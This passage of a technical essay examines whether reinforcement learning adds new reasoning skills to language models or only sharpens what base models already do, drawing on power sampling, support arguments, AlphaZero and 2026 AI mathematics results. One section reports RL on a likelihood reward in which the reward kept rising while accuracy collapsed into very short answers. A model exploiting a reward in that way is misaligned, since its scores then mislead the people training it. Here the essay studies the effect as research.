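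Model size doesn't explain the results well. RL produced combinations in 1.5-billion-parameter models in the biography experiment and in Park and colleagues' number puzzles, while a 7-billion-parameter model gained little on Sun and colleagues' combined problems. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues found that training on linked pairs helped with chains of three, but the benefit didn't grow steadily with model size. A model's competence at the task matters more than its size. In Pang and Wang's setting, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached only 27 per cent on familiar kinds of problem after RL, while a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 98 per cent within 20 steps. None of these experiments used a model near the size of the leading commercial ones, so they can't rule out an effect at that scale.

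Short training could also explain some of the negative results. The data-structure runs lasted 30 steps and the arithmetic runs 500 to 1,000, while the small network trained by Abdulsalam and colleagues began to use merged steps only after about 5,000 iterations. The models and tasks are too different for a direct comparison. A longer run might help a model that occasionally produces the right combination, but it would not help one whose only rewards come from lucky guesses.

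## How much of RL's gain can sharpening the base model explain?

If RL only makes a model favour answers it already preferred, better sampling from the base model should bring the same improvement without training. Such sampling recovers most of RL's gain on one standard mathematics benchmark, but training with a correctness reward does clearly better on harder competition problems. The comparison also depends on what "sharpening" means, because researchers use the word for three operations that can favour different answers.

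### Three operations called sharpening

Correctness reweighting, which the ideal RL policy performs, raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor and needs a checker.

Power sampling needs no checker. It raises the base model's probability for each complete answer to a power α greater than 1, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π_α(y) = π_base(y)^α / Σ π_base(y′)^α.

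If one answer is ten times as likely as another, α = 4 makes it 10,000 times as likely.

Low-temperature sampling applies the power to each next-token distribution separately, with a temperature of 1/α. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that this gives a different distribution from power sampling. Low-temperature sampling weights a token by the total probability of its possible continuations, while power sampling also gives the token extra weight if that probability is concentrated in a few of them.

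Suppose a model solves a problem by first choosing a method and then giving an answer. It sets up an equation 40 per cent of the time and estimates the other 60 per cent. With the equation, it answers 12 90 per cent of the time and 15 the other 10 per cent. When it estimates, it answers 10, 11 or 13 with equal probability. The table uses α = 4 and, in the last column, a reward for the answer 15 with b = 10.

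| Answer | Base model | Low temperature | Power distribution | Reward for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 36% | 16.5% | 77.8% | 0.04% |
| 15 | 4% | 0.003% | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 10, 11 or 13 (each) | 20% | 27.8% | 7.4% | 0.02% |

Low-temperature sampling favours estimating because that is the more likely first step, whereas the power distribution favours 12 because that is the most likely complete answer. Neither preference depends on which answer is correct. If the correct answer is 12, power sampling more than doubles the success rate. If it is 15, power sampling cuts the success rate from 4 per cent to about 0.012 per cent, while rewarding correct answers raises it to nearly 100 per cent.

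Power sampling can also make a correct answer less likely when the model can reach it in several ways. If all three estimates gave the same answer, that answer's total probability would fall from 60 to 22 per cent. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found a similar effect in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, where they sampled eight answers per problem and chose the final one by vote. Weighting the votes as the power distribution would, with α = 4, lowered accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, in the worst case from 34.1 to 15.7 per cent.

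### A reward from the model's own probabilities

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) formalise sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They ask how a model can improve by training on its own outputs without outside feedback, since this adds no information. They suggest that a model can contain knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. Finding a model's most likely answer can be extremely hard, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy, so the model can be used to score its own answers. Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards answers that score higher, and they analyse the simplest such score, log π_base(y), which is the log-probability of answer y under the base model.

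If this score replaces the correctness reward in the KL-penalised objective, the best policy is

π_base(y) e^(b log π_base(y)) / Z = π_base(y)^(1 + b) / Z,

which is the power distribution with α = 1 + b. Power sampling and ideal RLVR therefore follow the same formula with different rewards.

Huang and colleagues tested sharpening by sampling 50 answers and keeping the one with the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. They also proved a limit for methods that learn by sampling from the base model and computing the probabilities of the samples. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. This is a coverage condition, but it applies to the model's most likely answer, which may be wrong.

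### How Karan and Du sampled from the power distribution

The sum in the power distribution runs over every possible answer, so no program can compute it. Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two probabilities. They allowed up to 3,072 tokens per answer, in blocks of 192, and set α to 4. The procedure for each block is as follows:

1. The model writes the next 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
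2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program divides the new text's probability under the base model by the old text's and raises the result to the fourth power. It then multiplies by a correction for how much more easily the rewriting step produces one text than the other.
4. If the result is at least 1, the program keeps the new text. Otherwise, it keeps the new text with a probability equal to the result.
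5. After ten rewrites, the program moves on to the next block.

For example, if the correction is 1 and the new text is half as likely as the old one, the program keeps the new text one time in 16. With unlimited rewrites, the answers would follow the power distribution exactly.

Karan and Du compared this with GRPO training on competition mathematics problems. They tested the models on similar problems (MATH500), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

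| Model | Benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| | GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| | GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
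| | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| | GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved about 86 per cent of GRPO's improvement with both Qwen models. Low temperature alone achieved 67 and 54 per cent of it, so much of RL's apparent gain came from comparing it with a base model that samples too randomly. The results where power sampling beat GRPO are less informative, because the GRPO runs included no training on programming, and the Phi run barely improved the model's mathematics and made it worse at programming.

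With k attempts at each MATH500 problem, power sampling beat GRPO at every k above 1 and stayed ahead of the base model until the two converged at large k. It therefore improved single attempts without the loss of variety that usually follows RL.

The procedure generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du estimate that running it on a set of problems takes roughly as much compute as one pass of GRPO training over a set of the same size, with eight samples per problem. But the model only has to be trained once, while the sampler needs the extra compute for every question.

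### Faster versions, and doubts about what they sample

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, made the method up to ten times faster. They showed that a token's probability under the power distribution is its low-temperature weight multiplied by a factor for its continuations, and they estimated this factor from a few trial continuations. Their sampler raised the MATH500 score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 57.7 to 74.8 per cent, and that of DeepSeek-Math-7B from 36.2 to 46.4 per cent, compared with 49.2 per cent after GRPO. The paper's Metropolis–Hastings and GRPO scores for the two Qwen models match Karan and Du's to the last digit, so they are probably not a new replication.

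Ji and colleagues' sampler raised the GRPO-trained DeepSeek model's MATH500 score by only one point, which fits the idea that RL had already done much of the same sharpening. A majority vote over 16 ordinary answers took Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 78.9 per cent, slightly above GRPO and three points above their sampler.

Other researchers have made this sampling more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler that extends many partial answers in parallel and copies those with the highest weights. It is 7 to 40 times faster than Metropolis–Hastings at similar accuracy. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) concentrate the rewriting where the model's next-token predictions are uncertain.

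Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that none of the three samplers they examined, including Karan and Du's, reaches the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute. In one run of Power-SMC with 64 partial answers, a handful soon had nearly all the weight, and the final 64 answers grew from only six beginnings. At high α, the Metropolis–Hastings version accepted almost only changes that made the text more likely. A much simpler search, which wrote 16 answers in parallel and kept and copied the four most likely every 64 tokens, did nearly as well. With Qwen2.5-7B it scored 70.0 per cent on MATH500, against 70.6 for Power-SMC and 63.1 for low-temperature sampling. It therefore seems that the improvement comes from searching for likely answers and that matching the exact power distribution matters little.

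### Training with and without a correctness reward

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie made the most direct comparison in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026). Using the same RL framework, they rewarded one copy of a model for correct answers and another for answers to which the base model assigned high probability. They also tested power sampling, which requires no training. Power sampling nearly matched RL for correctness on MATH500, where a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 58.3 per cent before training, 65.8 with power sampling and 66.9 after RL for correctness.

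The result was different on harder exams. The next table gives scores for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 2024 AIME and HMMT 2025, another competition for secondary-school students.

| Method | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 16 attempts | HMMT, 1 attempt | HMMT, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.5% | 45.6% | 9.4% | 21.1% |
| Power sampling | 27.6% | 52.2% | 6.9% | 21.1% |
| RL on likelihood, best checkpoint | 35.4% | 60.0% | 13.6% | 30.0% |
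| RL on likelihood, final checkpoint | 12.0% | 23.3% | 4.9% | 10.0% |
| RL on correctness, final checkpoint | 40.9% | 66.7% | 16.6% | 32.2% |

The power-sampling scores are probably too low, because something in the set-up seems to have put the sampler at a disadvantage. With α = 1, the sampler should behave like the base model, yet it scored 22.4 per cent on AIME, about seven points below the base model's score. The comparison between the two kinds of RL is fairer. At its best checkpoint, RL on likelihood achieved about half the single-attempt gain of RL on correctness. But RL on likelihood still used some information about correct answers, because a developer has to measure accuracy to know when to stop training.

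As training on likelihood continued, accuracy collapsed even though the reward kept rising. The optimiser was therefore working, but the reward was a bad target. Longer answers have lower probabilities, so the most likely answers tend to be very short. When Mittal and colleagues computed the reward over a fixed number of tokens, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model finished at 60.0 per cent on MATH500 instead of 19.6 per cent.

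Talwar and colleagues ran into the same problem when they trained Qwen2.5-7B to match the power distribution. Its answers became too short to be useful. The instruction-tuned version, which had already learned to write answers of a reasonable length, improved from 73.1 to 78.4 per cent on MATH500 and from 35.9 to 41.0 on GPQA. Existing samplers may avoid overly short answers only because they don't fully match the power distribution.

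### When the right combination is unlikely

When power sampling matches RL on a benchmark, the base model must already have tended to give good solutions a higher probability than bad ones, since power sampling relies only on the base model's probabilities. In *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues describe the recurring pattern in this research, in which base models already give correct multi-step solutions a substantial probability and the difficulty is finding them. A match in scores doesn't show that RL made the same changes as power sampling, or even that the two methods solve the same problems.

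The pattern may not hold for combinations that a model rarely attempts. The model that could reverse "cat" and double its letters gave the correct answer about once in 11,000 attempts and nearly always stopped after one operation. If each answer has only one wording, the usual wrong answer is about 10,500 times as likely as the correct one. Power sampling with α = 4 increases that ratio to about 10^16. An ideal correctness reward with b = 20 would instead raise the probability of the correct answer above 99.99 per cent, but real training would have to sample that answer before it could reward it.

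Yuan and colleagues' string model had a similar problem before RL, when it usually left out the combination. Leaving out steps also tends to shorten an answer, which gives it a further advantage under the power distribution.

Karan and Du prove, however, that power sampling can favour a less likely token if what follows it is predictable enough. With α = 4, a plan that the model chooses once in 10,000 attempts can become more likely than the usual plan if the rare plan has only one possible continuation and the usual plan's probability is spread evenly over more than about 215,000. Long answers can have that many wordings. But the rare plan would gain because its text was predictable, so an equally predictable wrong plan would gain just as much. Running power sampling on Yuan and colleagues' pre-RL model would show how often this helps with combinations. Karan and Du, Ji and colleagues, and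 Mittal and colleagues all used standard benchmarks, on which the base models already solved some problems at the first attempt.

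## Which notion of support does each argument about RL need?

Sceptics' arguments about the limits of RL each depend on a different idea of what the base model can already do. The strongest is that RL can't learn from successes it never samples, but this limit depends on the model's success rates throughout training, not just the base model's. The other arguments rule out almost nothing or rely on premises that are false or unproven.

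### Possible outputs

The claim that RL cannot produce any output the base model couldn't produce is about exact support, the set of outputs with probability above zero. The claim is true of the ideal policy under a KL penalty. But it rules out almost no outputs, because the base model's softmax gives every text within the length limit a positive probability.

The argument would also show that distillation adds nothing, though Yue and colleagues accept that distillation can give a model something new. The model that learns from the stronger one ends in a softmax too, so before training it already gave a positive probability to every line of reasoning the stronger model wrote. Anyone who thinks that distillation expands what a model can do and RL does not must therefore be using a measure other than exact support, such as which problems the model solves in a practical number of attempts.

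### Successes that RL never samples

An RL run can reward a correct answer only if the model writes one. What matters is therefore the success rate at each point in training. Suppose a run visits a problem many times and samples G answers each time, and let s_t be the success rate at visit t. When these rates are small, the chance of at least one success during the run is about

1 − e^(−G(s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + …)).

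The base model's success rate is only the first term in the sum. In the earlier example of 500 visits with eight answers each, a constant rate of one in a million gave a 0.4 per cent chance of at least one success. If training on other problems doubles the rate every 50 visits, that chance rises to 34 per cent, even though the final rate is only about one in 2,000.

The premise holds at every moment of training, but a problem stays out of reach only if its success rate stays low for the whole run. Training on shorter problems can raise that rate. Training on failures may too, since Chen and colleagues improved pass@256 by training only on problems where all eight samples had failed.

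The argument is strong when nothing in the training set raises the rate. This happens if the model gets one essential step right only once in a million attempts, even on the shortest problems, or if a partly correct plan earns no more reward than a wrong one. A sceptic who uses this argument therefore has to describe the training problems as well as the base model.

### Repeated sampling as a test of what RL could do

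Suppose an evaluator samples a base model 1,000 times on each problem to learn what it could do after further training. The evaluator assumes that RL could never enable the model to solve the problems it failed every time. This test measures which problems are accessible at a fixed budget, so the assumption is safe only if RL never makes other problems accessible.

A success in this test is fairly good evidence that RL could make the model solve the problem more often, as long as the reasoning is sound. A failure is much weaker evidence that RL couldn't. A problem that the model solves once in 5,000 attempts on average has an 82 per cent chance of going unsolved in 1,000, and a long training run could still produce a success and reward it. Training on short problems can also make the model able to solve a long one, as in the earlier 20-step example. Testing the steps and some short chains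 separately would reveal potential that a test of whole problems misses.

Tests can also miss what a model can already do without further training. In 2026, OpenAI published solutions by Astra, then an unreleased model, to ten open mathematical problems. Marcus reports in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours using the already public model Fable. One of the ten results was that non-sofic groups exist, which answered a central question in group theory. thezvi writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that both Fable and OpenAI's public model Sol could prove this result in an ordinary chat.

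Knowing that a problem has a solution is a useful hint, so this was easier than being the first to solve the problems. Marcus suspects the real advance may have been finding which problems suited the method. The public models had already been through RL, so the episode shows that tests can understate a model's abilities, but it doesn't show what RL added.

### Will the gains run out?

If RL only made rare successes more frequent on a fixed set of problems, its gains would have a limit. In Yue and colleagues' run, the trained model's first-attempt score was about 25 percentage points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. If the base model's score with 256 attempts is taken as the limit, further training of this kind could add at most about 25 points to the first-attempt score.

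To conclude that RL in general will soon stop helping, we would need to show a limit on what a model can do by combining skills it already has. The number of combinations doesn't set such a limit, because the 25 string functions that Yuan and colleagues used can form 625 ordered pairs and nearly 10 million chains of five. The practical limits come from errors within each chain and from the amount of sampling needed to find the useful chains. Progress would slow sharply if each new gain took exponentially more sampling, but nobody has measured at what point this happens for large language models. The claim that gains will run out soon is therefore a forecast, and the mathematical results of 2026 count against it.

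### Must new abilities come from somewhere else?

Some sceptics say that only pretraining or distillation can supply new abilities. This argument requires the premise that RL can't create atomic skills, only rearrange those the model has.

The premise is nearly right for facts. A right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit of information per answer, and only about 0.00002 bits on average when the success rate is one in a million. To learn which of 10,000 people is an editor's business partner, a model needs about 13 bits. One sentence of training text can supply them, but a model learning only from rewards would have to guess thousands of times.

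The premise is doubtful for operations. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, RL taught models to use invented algebraic notations that they had almost never earned reward on at first, although some of the notations relied on familiar arithmetic. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, models regained missing atomic skills by practising combinations that included them.

A model can also come to reuse a combination of skills as a single step, as in Abdulsalam and colleagues' letter-rewriting task. Even if every atomic skill came from pretraining, RL could still teach the model to combine them.

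| Argument | What it needs | Does the premise hold? | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL cannot produce an output the base model could not | Exact support | Yes, for the ideal policy | Yes, but it excludes almost nothing |
| RL cannot learn what it never samples | Success rates throughout training | Yes, at each moment | Only if nothing else raises the success rate |
| Sampling the base model shows what RL could bring out | Accessible problems at a fixed budget | Not when RL can build up combinations | Successes are good evidence, failures are weak evidence |
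| Gains from RL must soon run out | A low limit on what existing skills can do in combination | Unknown | Yes, if the limit is low |
| New abilities must come from pretraining or distillation | RL cannot create atomic skills | Nearly for facts, doubtful for operations | No, because RL may still teach a model to combine skills |

### What carries over from AlphaZero

DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from only the rules and random moves, and went on to beat the strongest earlier programs. It had no pretraining on human games, so RL can't have merely drawn out an ability it already had. People who think RL can teach language models new reasoning often cite it for this reason.

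AlphaZero's network also used a softmax to assign probabilities to moves. Before training, it gave every legal move a positive probability, so every game that AlphaZero later won was already in its exact support. Yet the untrained network could not play chess well. RL can therefore produce a great deal of new ability without adding anything to exact support, and this part of the comparison carries over to language models.

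Self-play in Go guarantees a supply of successes, but RL on mathematics problems does not. Under the usual scoring rules of Go, one player always wins, so even a game between two random players produces a winner to learn from. As the program improves, so does its opponent, which keeps the program's win rate near one half. A mathematics problem has no opponent that adjusts to the model. A language model that chose uniformly at random from 100,000 tokens would write any particular 20-token answer once in 10^100 attempts on average. In practice, RL on language models depends on pretraining to make the first successes common enough to learn from.

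AlphaZero also searched through possible continuations before each move and trained its network to imitate the results, so it could learn from moves better than the network's first choices. The RLVR recipes described earlier have no such search and train the model on its own answers.

In a board game, the rules settle who won, and self-play provides an opponent of suitable strength. For language models, a model that writes practice problems for itself or for another model could partly replace the opponent. Yang and colleagues describe systems that adjust the difficulty this way, but note that the problems must stay varied and solvable and that the system needs a reliable way to check the answers. AlphaZero refutes the general claim that RL cannot create abilities, but these differences make it weak evidence about whether a particular run on a language model will do so.

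### Do the proofs of 2026 recombine known techniques?

In 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had worked on without success for decades. Mathematicians who have studied the proofs mostly describe them as new combinations of known techniques, though some also see new ideas in them.

In May, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had used a square grid and believed no arrangement could do much better. The model replaced the grid with points built from more complicated number systems, called number fields. OpenAI said that specialists in algebraic number theory knew these tools well and that the surprise was their use in geometry. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians simplified the proof and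 gave their reactions. In the abstract, they trace the crucial ideas, "at least in retrospect", to earlier work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh; Golod and Shafarevich; and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

Bloom explains that people had missed this combination because finding it required a mathematician to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, expect other number fields to help, and know enough of the relevant theory to see that existing theorems could finish the proof. Sawin adds that the most natural version of the idea, which uses one fixed number field, gives essentially the same bound as Erdős's grid, so trying a few different fields would suggest that the choice doesn't matter. The improvement comes from using a sequence of increasingly complex fields. The parity problems in the previous theory are similar, because there too a partly correct plan does no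 better than a wrong one.

Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof. He could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, without deep insight. That explanation fits fewer of the later results. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 of the results as counterexamples.

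One of these papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the spacing of prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the proof contains a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a trick of his own in the solutions to two very different problems and called those solutions deeply creative. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) refers to "clever new ideas" in all 372 cases.

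The two most famous results also built on earlier ideas. In September, OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In an AFP article carried by The Straits Times, *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), Benjamin Antieau said the system had followed an approach that other mathematicians had developed over many years. The Belgian Mathematical Society's *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related equations, credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the approach's basic ideas. Mohammed Abouzaid said in the AFP article that AI had not yet made the kind of creative leap that produces new mathematics.

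He said this before November, when Alpöge and Anthropic's internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In the announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, one of which was already new. Claude then far outpaced him. Amnon Shashua, who runs an AI company, was even more impressed by Claude's solution to a problem about the limits of computation. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, he says no human mathematician would have thought of using the tools Claude chose.

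Computational Complexity's *Two Erdos Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026) calls the distinction between recombining ideas and inventing them "very thin" and asks whether humans are good at coming up with new concepts either. Even if all these proofs only recombine known techniques, that was enough to solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics, which is evidence against a low limit on what a model can do with existing skills.

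### Why RL cannot take all the credit

We can't tell from these results how much RL contributed, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not fully disclosed how they trained the models. Larger networks, better pretraining data, fine-tuning on worked solutions or distillation could also explain the models' success.

Some of the credit for what a model achieves can also belong to how people organise the search. In *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems*, Metz (2026) reports that OpenAI used vast teams of AI agents on Navier–Stokes and that its researchers passed key ideas between the teams. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes another multi-agent system, which used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. The system carried partial results and failed attempts forward over 15 rounds and arrived at the central construction of OpenAI's unit distance proof.

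This explanation is less plausible for most of the October results. They took on average about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens. If one attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is enough for at most 2,000 attempts. The trained model could therefore find these solutions with fairly little computation, although they covered only 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. We don't know which stage of training made this possible. To find out what RL added, OpenAI would need to run the same search on the same problems with the model from before RL, using the same amount of computation.

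### When does a combination count as a new skill?

A sceptic can correctly object that if every combination counts as a new skill, RL will almost always add skills. A model that learns to chain the 25 string functions would gain nearly 10 million skills from chains of five alone, and almost any training that makes a model more reliable at long tasks would create skills by definition. Exact support has the opposite problem, because it makes it almost impossible for RL to add anything. A useful criterion has to be one that an RL run could either pass or fail.

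One requirement is success at a fixed budget. Before training, researchers could state that a problem counts as newly solved if the model's success rate rises from below one in 1,000 to above one in two. This excludes a model that only learns to box its answers, because it solves no more problems than before. But a model that memorises a single answer would pass, so the skill should also transfer to combinations that RL never rewarded. If it does, we can count the general procedure as one skill instead of counting each combination separately.

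Performing each step more reliably can produce both of these results, so researchers should also check whether the pattern of errors has changed. If the model used to leave out operations and now attempts them all but makes small errors, it has become better at choosing the steps. If it makes the same kinds of mistake less often, it has mainly become better at carrying out the steps. Measuring the success rate of each step separately and multiplying the rates shows how much of the gain greater reliability can explain.

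Yuan and colleagues' string experiment comes closest to meeting all three criteria. It showed transfer and a changed pattern of errors, but whether it met the budget criterion depends on chain length, because the starting model could already solve most two-function problems given enough attempts. The algebra experiment in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* does well on budget and transfer, but more reliable single steps seem to explain most of its gain.

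In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Gowers proposes a measure of difficulty that could help with borderline cases. It is the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof. An expert can replace a hint of k bits by trying all 2^k possible hints, so Gowers adjusts the measure to roughly 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to complete the proof with the right hint. The same arithmetic applies to a model that samples plans. If it chooses the right plan once in 10,000 attempts, it lacks about log₂(10,000), or 13, bits of guidance, which it could get from a hint or replace with about 10,000 attempts.

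Researchers could use this idea to test what RL has added by giving the starting model longer and longer hints until it matches the trained one. If one general instruction, such as "apply every function, starting from the inside", is enough for all the problems, RL has taught the model a habit that a single sentence could have brought out, which fits well with the sceptics' description of RL as elicitation. If the starting model needs a different hint for each problem, RL has taught it to work out the right steps for itself, and it is much harder to argue that the starting model already had the skill.
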